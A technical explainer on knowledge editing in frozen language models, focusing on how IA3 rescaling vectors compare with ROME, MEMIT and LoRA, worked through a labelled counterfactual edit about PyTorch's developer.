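# IA3 Rescaling Vectors for Editing Facts in Frozen Language Models

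## Facts, edits and fine-tuning in a frozen model

IA3 adapts a trained language model by multiplying some of its internal activations by learned vectors, leaving all the original weights unchanged. How much this can change the model's factual answers depends on how the model produces them and on what counts as a change.

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. After "Tim Cook is the CEO of", a large model puts most of its probability on "Apple". That answer depends on the model's weights, the billions of numbers set by training on large amounts of text, and it becomes outdated when the facts change. Knowledge editing is the attempt to change chosen answers without retraining the model from scratch or changing its other answers. A model is frozen if its original weights stay the same during editing.

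### One transformer layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, stacks of layers with the same design. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of some thousands of numbers. Every layer then adds two more vectors to it, one from an attention block and one from a feed-forward block. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, write the state of a token after layer l as

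h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

where a is the attention block's contribution and m the feed-forward block's. Because layers only ever add, the final vector equals the starting one plus everything the layers have contributed along the way. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. The model converts its last value, at the last token, into probabilities for what comes next.

Attention moves information between tokens. *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Large Models* (Han, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes how three weight matrices turn each token's vector into a query Q, a key K and a value V. The block compares one token's query with the keys of other tokens, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and outputs the weighted average of the values. This is written softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where d is the length of a key. The values therefore carry the information, and the queries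 and keys determine how much of it comes from each token. In a model that writes from left to right, a token receives no information from the tokens after it, so in "PyTorch was developed by", the computation at "PyTorch" cannot depend on the words "developed by".

The feed-forward block handles each token separately. One matrix expands the vector, typically to four times its length, a nonlinear function acts on each entry, and a second matrix brings the result back to the original size. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, write the output as a sum (leaving out a constant term):

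FF(x) = Σᵢ f(x·kᵢ) vᵢ

Each term is one feed-forward neuron, with an activation f(x·kᵢ) that depends on the input x and a fixed output vector vᵢ. Llama models use a gated variant in which the activation is a product of two numbers computed from x, but the output is still a sum of activations times fixed vectors.

### Where a fact is recalled

Geva and colleagues interpreted that sum as a lookup, in which kᵢ is a key that matches some pattern in the text and vᵢ is the value that the layer adds when the pattern appears. (These keys and values are unrelated to the ones in attention.) They took a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons in each layer, sampled ten neurons per layer, and gave graduate students the 25 text fragments that activated each neuron most. The students found at least one recurring pattern for every neuron. The patterns in the lower layers mostly involved wording, such as fragments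 ending in "substitutes", while those in the upper layers were more often topics, such as television shows.

The evidence on values is weaker. In the upper layers, a neuron's output vector favoured the token that followed its top fragment in at most about 3.5% of cases, which is far above chance (0.0004%) but far below what a lookup table would achieve. An answer also doesn't usually come from a single neuron. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual neuron in it. The key-value interpretation has nevertheless persisted, and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) starts from the same equation.

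*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing, a method for finding which contributions matter for a particular fact. It runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The clean run records every internal state while the model answers "Seattle". The corrupted run adds random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, which usually makes the answer wrong. The last run repeats the corruption but restores one clean state, at one token and one layer, then continues the computation. If "Seattle" regains probability, the answer depends on something in that state.

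The noise cut the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Restoring one state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 of those points. Feed-forward contributions at that token peaked at 6.6 points and attention contributions at 1.6. Meng and colleagues inferred that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model add properties of the subject at the end of its name, and that attention in later layers copies them to the end of the prompt. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (Guo, Mao and Guo, 2026) still gives much the same account of left-to-right models, in which properties first accumulate at the subject's position and selection by relation happens later, at the final position.

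Causal tracing is decent evidence of where a model recalls a fact, but a poor guide to where to edit it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared tracing effects with editing success on 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

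### What counts as an edit

Editing research writes a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. An edit keeps the subject and relation and replaces the object, which Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MQuAKE*, abbreviate as (s, r, o → o*). PyTorch, a software library for machine learning, came from Meta, so one possible edit is

(PyTorch, developer, Meta → Google)

The new object is false, as is usual. CounterFact, the dataset of 21,919 edits that Meng and colleagues built alongside causal tracing, consists of false statements to which the unedited model assigns a low probability. If an update were true, the model might already assign the new answer a fairly high probability.

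*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes modification, where an edit overrides an object the model already gives, from injection, where the model has no stored answer and the edit supplies one, as with a library released after training ended. Whether an edit is a modification or an injection depends on the model as well as the fact. The PyTorch edit, for example, is a modification for any model that answers "Meta" before the edit. Researchers usually check by asking the model several differently worded questions beforehand. Models often lack facts about obscure subjects, so Cohen and colleagues added a set of edits about subjects with much-read Wikipedia pages, for which a model is more likely to have an answer to override.

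*Editing Large Language Models* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) formally defines the three standard measures of a successful edit. Reliability is the share of edited prompts on which the model's most probable answer is the new one. For example, "Who developed PyTorch?" should now give "Google". Generalisation is the same share over rewordings that the edit did not use, such as "Which company created the PyTorch library?". Locality is the share of unrelated prompts on which the edited model answers exactly as the original did. For example, "Who developed React?", which asks about another Meta library, should still give "Meta". An edit that made "Google" more likely after any question about software would do well on the first two measures but fail on locality.

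Locality requires an edited model to keep its original outputs on unrelated inputs, even where those outputs are wrong. In *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021) defend this requirement on the practical grounds that the people running a model may have tested its existing behaviour at length.

Scores under these names are not always comparable. CounterFact counts an edit as effective once the new object is more probable than the old one, a lower bar than requiring it to be the most probable answer. The choice of unrelated questions matters even more. Meng and colleagues found that testing on random facts, as the older zsRE benchmark does, detects little damage, because an edit's side effects fall mostly on similar subjects. CounterFact therefore tests neighbouring subjects that share the original object, as React does with PyTorch. *KLOD* (2026) reports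 two fine-tuning editors whose locality collapsed on CounterFact despite high reliability and generalisation.

### Consequences several steps away

If Google had developed PyTorch, the answer to "In which city is the company that developed PyTorch based?" would change from Menlo Park to Mountain View. Generalisation tests miss this question because they use rewordings of the edited question, and locality tests miss it because they use unrelated ones. A model can learn to produce "Google" after a certain kind of prompt and still give its old answer to this question.

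MQuAKE, a benchmark by Zhong and colleagues, consists of such questions, each built on a chain of two to four facts. They kept only chains whose individual facts GPT-J could recall before editing, so that a missing fact would not be mistaken for a failure to combine facts. After edits with ROME, described below, GPT-J recalled 88.3% of the edited facts but answered only 7.4% of the multi-step questions correctly, down from 40.5% before editing. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) scores the edited fact, the unedited fact and the combined question separately, and distinguishes edits to the first step from edits to the second. The separate scores help to show whether an edit failed, damaged the unedited fact, or succeeded but was not used to answer the combined question.

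Cohen and colleagues also test consequences that don't depend on a chain of facts, including whether an edit reaches other names for the same subject and whether a symmetric relation such as "sibling" changes in both directions. Yao and colleagues group reversed questions, aliases and one-step inferences under "portability". Portability remains the main weakness of editing methods. *EtCon* (2025), whose method is trained only on single-step questions, reports portability far below its reliability.

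### Routes to an edit

Full fine-tuning, the simplest method, continues training on text that states the new fact and can change every weight to make that text more probable. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) report in *LoRA* that training GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, this way takes 1.2 terabytes of memory, and each tuned version must be stored as another full-size model. For factual edits, the training objective also does nothing to protect the model's other answers. Some editing methods limit how much the weights can change, but De Cao and colleagues point out that a small change in weights can still alter the output for many inputs.

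Locate-then-edit methods compute a change to particular weights. The best known is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng and colleagues introduced together with causal tracing. It treats the second feed-forward matrix W as a memory in which the whole vector of neuron activations serves as the key and the block's output as the value, a different view from Geva's neuron-by-neuron one. For the PyTorch edit, ROME would average the activations at the last token of "PyTorch" over a set of random preceding texts, giving a key k*. It would then search by gradient descent for an output v* that makes the model answer "Google", with a penalty if the model's continuation of "PyTorch is a" drifts. Finally it changes the matrix so that k* produces v*:

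W → W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

C records which activation patterns are common in ordinary text (in practice, Wikipedia) and steers the change away from them. The edit is called "rank one" because the added matrix is a column times a row. It works in only one direction, so a question that starts from Google and asks for its libraries would need a separate edit. MEMIT, from *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, solves for many keys and values together and spreads the change roughly equally over several layers (six in GPT-J). Meng and colleagues used it to insert up to 10,000 facts at once. Related methods, such as that of De Cao and colleagues, train a second network to predict the weight change.

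External memory leaves the weights unchanged and keeps new facts in a separate store. MeLLo, which Zhong and colleagues proposed along with MQuAKE, prompts the model to split a question into parts, answer each one provisionally, and check the answer against the stored edits before going on. The original fact stays in the weights, so without the store the model reverts to the old answer that PyTorch belongs to Meta. External memory is hard to beat for accuracy. In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) found that a simple retrieval baseline outperformed every weight editor they tried, in every condition. They offer a geometric explanation for the editors' poor results. A model's hidden states hardly vary along some directions, so even a small shift along one of them is huge relative to normal variation. This argument concerns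 only relative size, and Ren and colleagues do not assume that those directions carry anything important.

Parameter-efficient fine-tuning, or PEFT, trains by gradient descent as full fine-tuning does, but only on a small set of parameters. Han and colleagues sort the methods by where those parameters come from. Some methods add new ones to the frozen model, others pick out a few existing weights to train, and others again train a compact substitute for a full weight change that can later be folded into the model. The most familiar PEFT method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), is of this last kind. It freezes a weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices whose product it adds:

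W + BA

If W maps d_in numbers to d_out numbers, A is an r by d_in matrix and B is d_out by r, with the rank r far smaller than either dimension. B starts at zero, so training begins from the unaltered model. Adding BA to W after training makes the adapted model as fast as the original, and subtracting it undoes the change. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the number of trained parameters per matrix as r(d_in + d_out). For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at rank 8, that is 65,536 parameters, compared with 16.8 million in W.

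Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two was enough to adapt GPT-3, but they tested it on tasks such as summarising conversations and writing database queries, not on learning new facts. The algebra gives a more direct reason to think that low rank doesn't prevent a single edit. ROME's update is a column times a row, and so is BA at rank 1, so LoRA could in principle represent any change that ROME makes to a feed-forward matrix, if applied to the same matrix. But LoRA lacks ROME's formula for finding that change, and it has no equivalent of C to protect other inputs. It has to find the change by gradient descent on the training examples.

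## How IA3 rescales a model's activations

IA3 rescales a frozen model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input, whereas LoRA adds a trained matrix to a weight matrix. Liu, Tam and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* as (IA)³, for "Infused Adapter by Inhibiting and Amplifying Inner Activations". They wanted an alternative to in-context learning, in which the model has to process worked examples in the prompt again with every request. The new method had to add very few parameters, learn a task from a few dozen examples, and allow one batch to mix requests for different tasks. Mixed batches are awkward for methods that change the weights, because each task needs its own version of the model. Liu and colleagues chose to rescale activations because they are easier to treat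 separately for each request.

### The three vectors

IA3 gives each layer a vector l_k for the attention keys, a vector l_v for the attention values and a vector l_ff for the feed-forward activations. Each entry is a gain, the number by which IA3 multiplies one channel. With ⊙ for entry-by-entry multiplication, the attention formula becomes

softmax(Q(l_k ⊙ Kᵀ)/√d)(l_v ⊙ V)

and the feed-forward block becomes

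W₂(l_ff ⊙ f(W₁x))

where W₁ is the matrix that expands the token's vector and W₂ the one that brings it back to size. Every gain starts at 1, so before training the model computes exactly what it did without IA3. After training, the same gains apply to every token of every prompt.

The key gains change how strongly a query attends to each token. The score between a query q and a key k is a sum over channels, and IA3 multiplies each term by a gain, so the score becomes Σⱼ lⱼqⱼkⱼ/√d. Suppose the query is (1, 1) and two earlier tokens have the keys (2, 0) and (0, 2). Without the division by √d, both tokens score 2 and attention splits evenly between them. With l_k = (1.5, 1), the scores become 3 and 2, and the first token gets 73% of the weight. In this formula, a separate vector for the queries would be redundant, since multiplying the query by l gives the same scores as multiplying the keys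 by l.

The value gains change the vectors that attention averages, but not the percentages it uses to weight them. All tokens share the same gains, so scaling the values before averaging them gives the same result as scaling the average. An output matrix then multiplies each channel of the average by a fixed vector, and the block adds the results to the residual stream. Each value gain therefore scales how much of one fixed vector is added to the stream, by the same factor whichever token the information came from.

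Feed-forward gains work in much the same way. In the neuron-by-neuron form of Geva and colleagues, the block now outputs

FF(x) = Σᵢ lᵢ f(x·kᵢ) vᵢ

A gain of 2 doubles neuron i's contribution, a gain of 0 removes it, and a negative gain reverses its sign. The method doesn't require gains to be positive or close to 1. A gain can scale or reverse the output vector vᵢ but can't otherwise change its direction. It also doesn't change the input pattern that activates the neuron, at least within that layer.

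If the causal-tracing account of factual recall is roughly right, l_ff in the middle layers rescales the feed-forward activations that supply properties of "PyTorch" at the end of its name, and l_v in later layers rescales the values that attention copies from there to the end of the question. Both vectors are therefore in sensible places for a factual edit, although they can only rescale existing channels.

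### What training updates

Training runs ordinary gradient descent on text with the desired answers and updates only the gains. For a feed-forward gain, the gradient of the loss L is

∂L/∂lᵢ = Σₜ aᵢ(t) (vᵢ · g(t))

where aᵢ(t) is the neuron's activation at token t before rescaling and g(t) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the block's output at that token. A gain therefore rises if its neuron is active where more of vᵢ would make the desired answer likelier, and falls if more of vᵢ would make it less likely.

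If a neuron's activation is zero throughout the training text, its gain gets a gradient of zero and stays at 1. But few activations in recent models are exactly zero, so nearly every gain gets some gradient. Optimisers such as Adam divide each gradient by its recent size, so even gains with tiny gradients can change appreciably. Training on a single fact therefore doesn't by itself confine the change to a few relevant neurons.

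IA3 saves memory because it doesn't store gradients and optimiser statistics for billions of weights. The gradient still has to pass back through the frozen layers to reach the gains in earlier ones, so the computer must keep intermediate activations, as in full fine-tuning.

Gains also need their own learning rate. Liu and colleagues used 0.003, ten times their rate for full fine-tuning. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026), which compares IA3, LoRA and small added networks in a model for predicting brain activity, chose a separate rate for each method, ranging from 0.0003 to 0.01, because a good rate for one family of methods doesn't transfer to another. If an editing comparison trained IA3 at LoRA's usual rate, undertraining could easily look like a lack of capacity.

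### The parameter count in Phi-3-mini

Phi-3-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters, is the subject of the only known factual edit with IA3. The configuration in Hugging Face's *Phi-3* gives it 32 layers, a width of 3,072 and a feed-forward width of 8,192. Keys and values are as wide as the model, so each layer gets 3,072 + 3,072 + 8,192 = 14,336 gains. LoRA adds r(d_in + d_out) parameters for each matrix at the same three sites.

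| Site | Matrix (inputs → outputs) | IA3 gains | LoRA parameters, rank 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys | 3,072 → 3,072 | 3,072 | 49,152 |
| Values | 3,072 → 3,072 | 3,072 | 49,152 |
| Feed-forward output | 8,192 → 3,072 | 8,192 | 90,112 |
| One layer | | 14,336 | 188,416 |
| All 32 layers | | 458,752 | 6,029,312 |

IA3's gains make up about 0.012% of the model, and LoRA's parameters about 0.16%. At two bytes per number, the IA3 adapter takes 0.9 MB and the LoRA adapter 12 MB. Even at rank 1, LoRA would need 753,664 parameters here, which is still more than IA3 uses. IA3 has no equivalent of LoRA's rank, so a user who finds it too weak can add gains at other sites but can't enlarge the adapter at the existing ones.

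Many newer models have fewer gains for their size because they use grouped-query attention, in which several attention heads share one set of keys and values. If four heads shared each set in a model otherwise like Phi-3-mini, l_k and l_v would each shrink to 768 entries, and every gain in them would affect four heads.

### Merging the gains into the weights

Every gain sits next to a matrix multiplication, so the matrix can absorb it. For keys and values,

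l ⊙ (Wx) = (diag(l)W)x

where diag(l) is the matrix with the gains on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The left side computes Wx and then rescales the result. The right side multiplies each row of W by its gain beforehand. If the layer also adds a constant vector to Wx, the merge has to rescale that too. In the feed-forward block the gains come before the matrix W₂, so they multiply its columns instead:

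W₂(l ⊙ h) = (W₂ diag(l))h

with h for the vector of neuron activations. Column i of W₂ is the output vector vᵢ, and merging replaces it with lᵢvᵢ. The merged model has the same architecture as the original and runs at the same speed.

*PEFT-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of PEFT methods, defines reparametrisation as transforming a model's original parameters into other ones. IA3 does not do this during training, so in that sense it edits a model "without reparameterising" it. Han and colleagues classify IA3 as an additive method and LoRA as a reparameterising one. But the finished model computes the same function as a model with rescaled weights, and merging the gains into the weights produces that model.

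LoRA can also leave the weights unchanged, because a program can compute Wx and B(Ax) separately and add the results without ever forming W + BA. Both methods can therefore run as an attachment or as a change to the weights. The more important difference for editing is that LoRA adds a low-rank matrix to W, while IA3 multiplies W by a diagonal matrix, so they can produce different sets of models.

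### Undoing a merged edit

In exact arithmetic, dividing each row or column by its gain reverses a merge, but computers round. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and merges a gain of 1.13 into a weight of 0.995. It stores the product, 1.12435, as 1.12, and dividing by 1.13 then gives 0.991. The 16-bit formats common for language models also round, so errors may accumulate when an operator merges and unmerges many edits in succession.

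A gain of exactly zero is worse because it replaces a whole row or column of weights with zeros, which division can't undo. A gain very near zero can do the same if the products are too small for the number format. LoRA also has the rounding problem, since undoing it means subtracting BA from rounded weights, but that subtraction is always defined.

Keeping the gains separate avoids these problems, because the model's weights never change and removing the gains restores the original model exactly. MindNLP's *IA3*, a version of the method for Huawei's MindSpore framework, has one function that merges the gains before removing the adapter and another that removes it without merging. An optional check before merging detects invalid numbers, but it doesn't flag zeros, which are valid. The software cannot merge gains into a model whose weights are in 8-bit or 4-bit form. Anyone who needs to merge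 an edit but might want to undo it later should keep a copy of the original matrices.

### Several adapters on one model

Keeping the gains separate also lets one running model give different users different facts. A server can process many requests in one batch and multiply each request's activations by that user's own vectors. For example, one request could use the gains for the PyTorch edit while another uses gains of 1 throughout and gets the original model's answer.

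LoRA needs more computation for such a batch. *3-in-1* (2024) explains that each request has its own pair of low-rank matrices, so the server has to do batched matrix multiplications, while IA3 needs only element-wise ones. *Batched Low-Rank Adaptation of Foundation Models* (2023) proposes a method between the two, which multiplies every entry of a weight matrix W by the matching entry of a low-rank matrix specific to the request. IA3 is the special case in which all the entries in a row (or column) get the same factor. The general method can still use element-wise operations on the inputs and outputs of W, but it needs more of them as the rank rises.

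LoRA had better software support for a long time. *Scute* (2026) reports that serving engines batch requests for LoRA adapters but reject other kinds, and that converting those to LoRA reduces accuracy or uses more memory. IA3 has this problem because its weight change, (diag(l) − I)W, can have as high a rank as W itself, even though it takes only one number per channel to describe. *Scute* puts LoRA, IA3 and four other methods into a common form and modifies vLLM, a widely used serving engine, so that different kinds of adapter can share a batch. Its speed measurements use artificial adapters with realistic shapes on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

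Combining several edits for the same user is more complicated. If two IA3 adapters are active at once, their gains multiply, so a channel with gains of 2 and 3 is multiplied by 6. Hugging Face's *PEFT documentation* also uses "merging" to mean taking a weighted average of adapters, which would give 2.5 with equal weights of 0.5. It recommends weights that add up to 1. With any other total, a channel with a gain of 1 in every adapter would still be rescaled.

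alexrs, in *Combine multiple (IA)^3 Adapters and delete (IA)^3 adapters*, proposed the averaging function to the library in 2023. A reviewer, Benjamin Bossan, objected that it didn't reproduce the output of the adapters when all were active, and confirmed this with a test in which multiplication did. Neither knew of any evidence on which way works better. For factual edits, averaging has an obvious drawback. If one edit needs a gain of 1.5 on a channel that the other leaves at 1, the average is 1.25, and half of the change is gone. Multiplication keeps the 1.5, but edits that use the same channel compound each other.

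### Where software applies the gains

Users of Hugging Face's PEFT library, a standard implementation, must specify which modules to scale and whether to scale each one's input or output. According to Hugging Face's *IA3*, the gains multiply a module's output unless the user designates the module as feed-forward, in which case they multiply its input. For Llama-style models, it recommends scaling the key matrix, the value matrix and the second feed-forward matrix, and designating only the last as feed-forward. In a model the size of Phi-3-mini, the second feed-forward matrix has 8,192 inputs, which are the neuron activations that l_ff scales in the original formula. If the matrix were not designated as feed-forward, the gains would instead scale the 3,072 numbers that the block adds to the residual stream, and could no longer turn individual neurons up or down.

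AI2 Tango, a library from the Allen Institute for AI with code adapted from that of Liu and colleagues, departs from this formula. In models such as GPT-2 and GPT-J, it scales the output of the first feed-forward matrix before applying the nonlinear function, so a neuron's activation becomes f(l(x·k)) instead of l·f(x·k). With GPT-2's smooth nonlinearity, an input of 1 gives an activation of 0.84, which a gain of 2 raises to 1.68 in the original method and 1.95 in Tango. For an input of −1, the same gain changes the activation from −0.16 to −0.32 in the original method, amplifying it, but to −0.05 in Tango, suppressing it. Tango also applies the gains only while they are marked as trainable, so freezing them after an edit would turn the edit off.

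Gated feed-forward layers, as in Llama and Phi-3, compute each activation as a product s(g)·u, where g and u come from separate matrices and s is a nonlinear function. Scaling u has the same effect as scaling the product, so it matches the original IA3 formula, and the gain can be merged into the matrix that computes u. Scaling g has a different effect because the gain passes through s.

Phi-3-mini stores the query, key and value matrices as one fused matrix, and the two matrices that produce g and u as another. Hugging Face's method scales a module's whole output, so it would give the fused attention matrix 9,216 gains, a third of them on queries, and raise the total per layer from 14,336 to 17,408. For fused matrices, Tango's code scales only the last two thirds of the output, which hold the keys and values. This works only if the three parts have the same width, as they do in Phi-3-mini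 but not in models with grouped-query attention. The second feed-forward matrix is separate in Phi-3-mini, so scaling its input works as usual.

The extra query gains would not be entirely redundant in this model either. Phi-3-mini represents word order by rotating pairs of query and key channels through an angle that depends on a token's position. This rotation comes between the query gains and the key gains, so one can't always replace the other. Gains on the output of the key matrix can merge into that matrix because they act before the rotation. Gains after the rotation could merge only if both channels of each pair had the same gain.

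In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many feed-forward networks, the user has to decide whether to add gains to these experts too. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* runs IA3 both with and without gains on the experts. "IA3" in a paper's methods section can therefore mean several interventions, and an editing result is hard to reproduce unless the paper names the modules and states whether it scaled their inputs or outputs.

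### The original few-shot results

Liu and colleagues tested IA3 on T0, a model that others had fine-tuned on a large mixture of tasks. They ran most of their comparisons on its 3-billion-parameter version, T0-3B, using nine datasets from outside that mixture. The tasks in these datasets were completing a sentence or story, judging whether one statement follows from another, working out what a pronoun refers to, and telling apart the senses of a word. Each training set had 20 to 70 examples, and training ran for 1,000 steps with eight examples per step.

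IA3 averaged 64.6% accuracy and was the only PEFT method tested that beat full fine-tuning, which averaged 63.3%. It had 540,000 gains, while LoRA at rank 4 had 9.1 million parameters. IA3 and LoRA scored close to each other on several datasets, and LoRA was sometimes ahead. IA3 led by 59.8% to 56.8% on Winogrande, a pronoun test, but LoRA led by 88% to 87% on COPA, which asks for the likelier cause or effect of an event. The one-point difference on COPA means little, because the middle half of each method's results there spanned three to five points.

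The training objective affected the results more than the choice between IA3 and full fine-tuning. Besides raising the probability of the right answer, Liu and colleagues lowered that of the wrong options and corrected for differences in answer length. These additions raised full fine-tuning's score by 2.6 points, from 60.7% to 63.3%. With the same additions, IA3 scored 1.3 points higher than full fine-tuning.

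The final recipe, T-Few, first trained the gains on T0's own task mixture for 100,000 steps and then on each new task, so they no longer started at 1 when training on a new task began. This extra training raised the average for T0-3B to 65.8%. With the 11-billion-parameter T0, T-Few reached 72.4%, against 66.6% for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 with examples in its prompt. It also scored 75.8% on RAFT, a benchmark of practical classification tasks, where the human baseline was 73.5%. The vectors for one task took up 4.2 MB, about a million gains at four bytes each, so ten thousand sets would need roughly as much disk space as the model. Training took half an hour on one graphics processor and cost about $2.

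These results were impressive in 2022, but they are weak evidence about factual edits. All the tasks were classification or multiple choice. The evaluation ranked a fixed list of possible answers by probability and checked whether the right one came first, so the model never had to generate an answer. In most of the tasks, the input also contained the information needed to decide, and training mainly had to teach the model which judgement to make. An edit has to attach a new object to one particular subject, override the old one, and leave similar subjects alone. Liu and colleagues had no reason to measure anything comparable to locality, and didn't. Their efficiency comparison doesn't carry over well either, because it assumes a typical prompt of 41 worked examples, while a prompt can state one new fact in a sentence.

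### IA3 in 2026

LoRA now gets far more attention than IA3. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) gives LoRA three subsections and the other PEFT approaches one. Hugging Face still supports IA3 and calls it an excellent choice for anyone who needs the smallest possible adapter, but suggests LoRA for users who want the most widely tested method or a choice of many variants. Researchers mostly use IA3 for comparison, as in *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding*, where LoRA is the main method.

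IA3 still works, and *Scute* makes it more practical to serve at large scale. IA3's small number of parameters could be a handicap for some purposes, since teaching a model a new language or a large body of knowledge may well take more than half a million gains. Editing a model's knowledge of who developed PyTorch is a much smaller job, and any obstacle there is more likely to come from limits on what a gain can do than from the number of gains.

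## What the algebra of rescaling allows and forbids

Consider an IA3 adapter that rescales the feed-forward activations of one layer and changes nothing else. If neuron j has the activation aⱼ(x) for an input x and the output vector vⱼ, the gains change the block's output by

Δ(x) = Σⱼ (lⱼ − 1) aⱼ(x) vⱼ

Only the activations in this sum depend on the input. A gain vector can therefore affect two inputs differently only if they activate different neurons, or the same neurons in different proportions.

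For a single input, the gains can produce nearly any output. A layer of Phi-3-mini has 8,192 output vectors with 3,072 entries each, and if most of the neurons are active, some combination of those vectors gives any target output, including the vector v* that ROME would compute to make the model answer "Google". *See Further for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning* (2024) describes IA3 as scaling the subspace of a matrix's right singular vectors, which are the directions on its input side. Merging the gains into W₂ can't add new output directions, which also matters for forgetting, but the outputs of W₂ can normally span all 3,072 dimensions already.

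Amplifying a neuron amplifies all of its effects. According to *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (2022), if later layers are ignored, adding aⱼvⱼ to the residual stream multiplies each token's unnormalized probability by the exponential of the dot product of aⱼvⱼ with that token's embedding. A gain of lⱼ therefore raises this factor to the power lⱼ. For example, if a neuron triples the unnormalized probability of "Google" and doubles that of "Microsoft", a gain of 2 changes the factors to nine and four.

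### Two neurons and two libraries

A layer with two neurons can show the difficulty. Its output is a pair of scores for (Meta, Google), and the higher score decides the answer. Neuron 1 has the output vector (2, 0), so it raises only the Meta score, and neuron 2 has (0, 1), so it raises only the Google score. The two neurons' activations are (1, 1) on the PyTorch prompt and (1, 0.8) on the React prompt. Before any edit, the scores are (2, 1) for PyTorch and (2, 0.8) for React, so the answer to both is Meta.

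With gains l₁ and l₂, PyTorch scores (2l₁, l₂) and React (2l₁, 0.8l₂). The edit has to make Google win for PyTorch but not for React, which means

0.8l₂ < 2l₁ < l₂

This is possible only if both gains are positive and l₁/l₂ lies between 0.4 and 0.5.

| Change to the layer | PyTorch (Meta, Google) | React (Meta, Google) |
|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | (2, 0.8) |
| Gains (0.4, 1.4) | (0.8, 1.4) | (0.8, 1.12) |
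| Gains (0.45, 1) | (0.9, 1) | (0.9, 0.8) |
| Rank-one update | (2, 2.2) | (2, 0.8) |

Gains of (0.4, 1.4) flip both answers. Gains of (0.45, 1) flip only the PyTorch answer, but they shrink Meta's lead on React from 1.2 to 0.1. With these gains, when neuron 1's activation is 1, the answer is Google if neuron 2's activation exceeds 0.9. A reworded React question with activations (1, 0.95) would therefore get the wrong answer, and a reworded PyTorch question with activations (1, 0.85) would still get the old answer, Meta.

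The rank-one update in the last row adds the matrix ukᵀ to the output matrix, with k = (−0.8, 1) and u = (0, 6). For activations a, this adds u multiplied by k·a to the output. React's activations give k·a = −0.8 + 0.8 = 0, so its scores don't change. PyTorch's give 0.2, which adds 1.2 to Google's score. The update changes neuron 1's output vector from (2, 0) to (2, −4.8), so the neuron now lowers Google's score as well as raising Meta's. It also changes neuron 2's output vector to (0, 7), and for React the two changes cancel. Gains could never turn (2, 0) into (2, −4.8), but LoRA at rank 1 could represent the whole update.

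Neither method could separate the prompts at this layer if their activation patterns were parallel. If React's activations were (0.8, 0.8), its scores would be 0.8 times PyTorch's for any output matrix, so the two answers would always match.

Parallel patterns occur in practice. For example, a left-to-right model computes identical activations at the token "PyTorch" in "PyTorch was developed by" and "PyTorch is written in". Any edit to the output matrix therefore adds the same vector at that token for both prompts. The edit can change the developer without changing the programming language only if that vector has a component that later layers use only when the prompt is about the developer.

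### Counting equations in a Phi-3-mini layer

The same reasoning applies to a full-sized layer. Preserving its output exactly at one token requires Δ(x) = 0, which gives 3,072 equations, one per entry. The unknowns are the 8,192 values of lⱼ − 1, so 5,120 degrees of freedom remain. Preserving a second token leaves 2,048. A third brings the total to 9,216 equations, more than there are unknowns, and even a short question usually has more than three tokens. With three tokens preserved, the only solution is a gain of 1 everywhere, except for coincidental values of the weights and activations.

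This count assumes that the equations are independent. Giannou, Rajput and Papailiopoulos (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Tuning Only the Normalization Layers*, prove a lemma that covers the case of random numbers. Stacking the equations for three tokens gives a matrix with one column per neuron. Column j holds three copies of vⱼ, each multiplied by the neuron's activation at one of the tokens. With 9,216 neurons the matrix would be square, and the lemma implies that it would be invertible with probability 1 if the weights and activations came independently from continuous distributions. Any 8,192 of its columns would then be independent. A trained model's weights and activations aren't random, so the count is only a guide. For example, two prompts with nearly parallel activations impose nearly the same equations.

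The count also assumes dense activations, which is reasonable for Phi-3-mini. *Surgical Knowledge Rewrite in Compact LLMs* (2025), the study that edited the PyTorch fact with IA3, mentions that the model's feed-forward layers use SwiGLU, and SwiGLU activations are almost never exactly zero.

If activations were sparse, with each input activating only 10% of the neurons, a preserved token would generically fix only the gains of its roughly 819 active neurons. An edit could then use neurons that are active for PyTorch but not for any preserved token. These neurons would eventually run out as more tokens were preserved. If the activation patterns were independent, about 100 of PyTorch's 819 neurons would remain free after 20 preserved tokens, and about four after 50.

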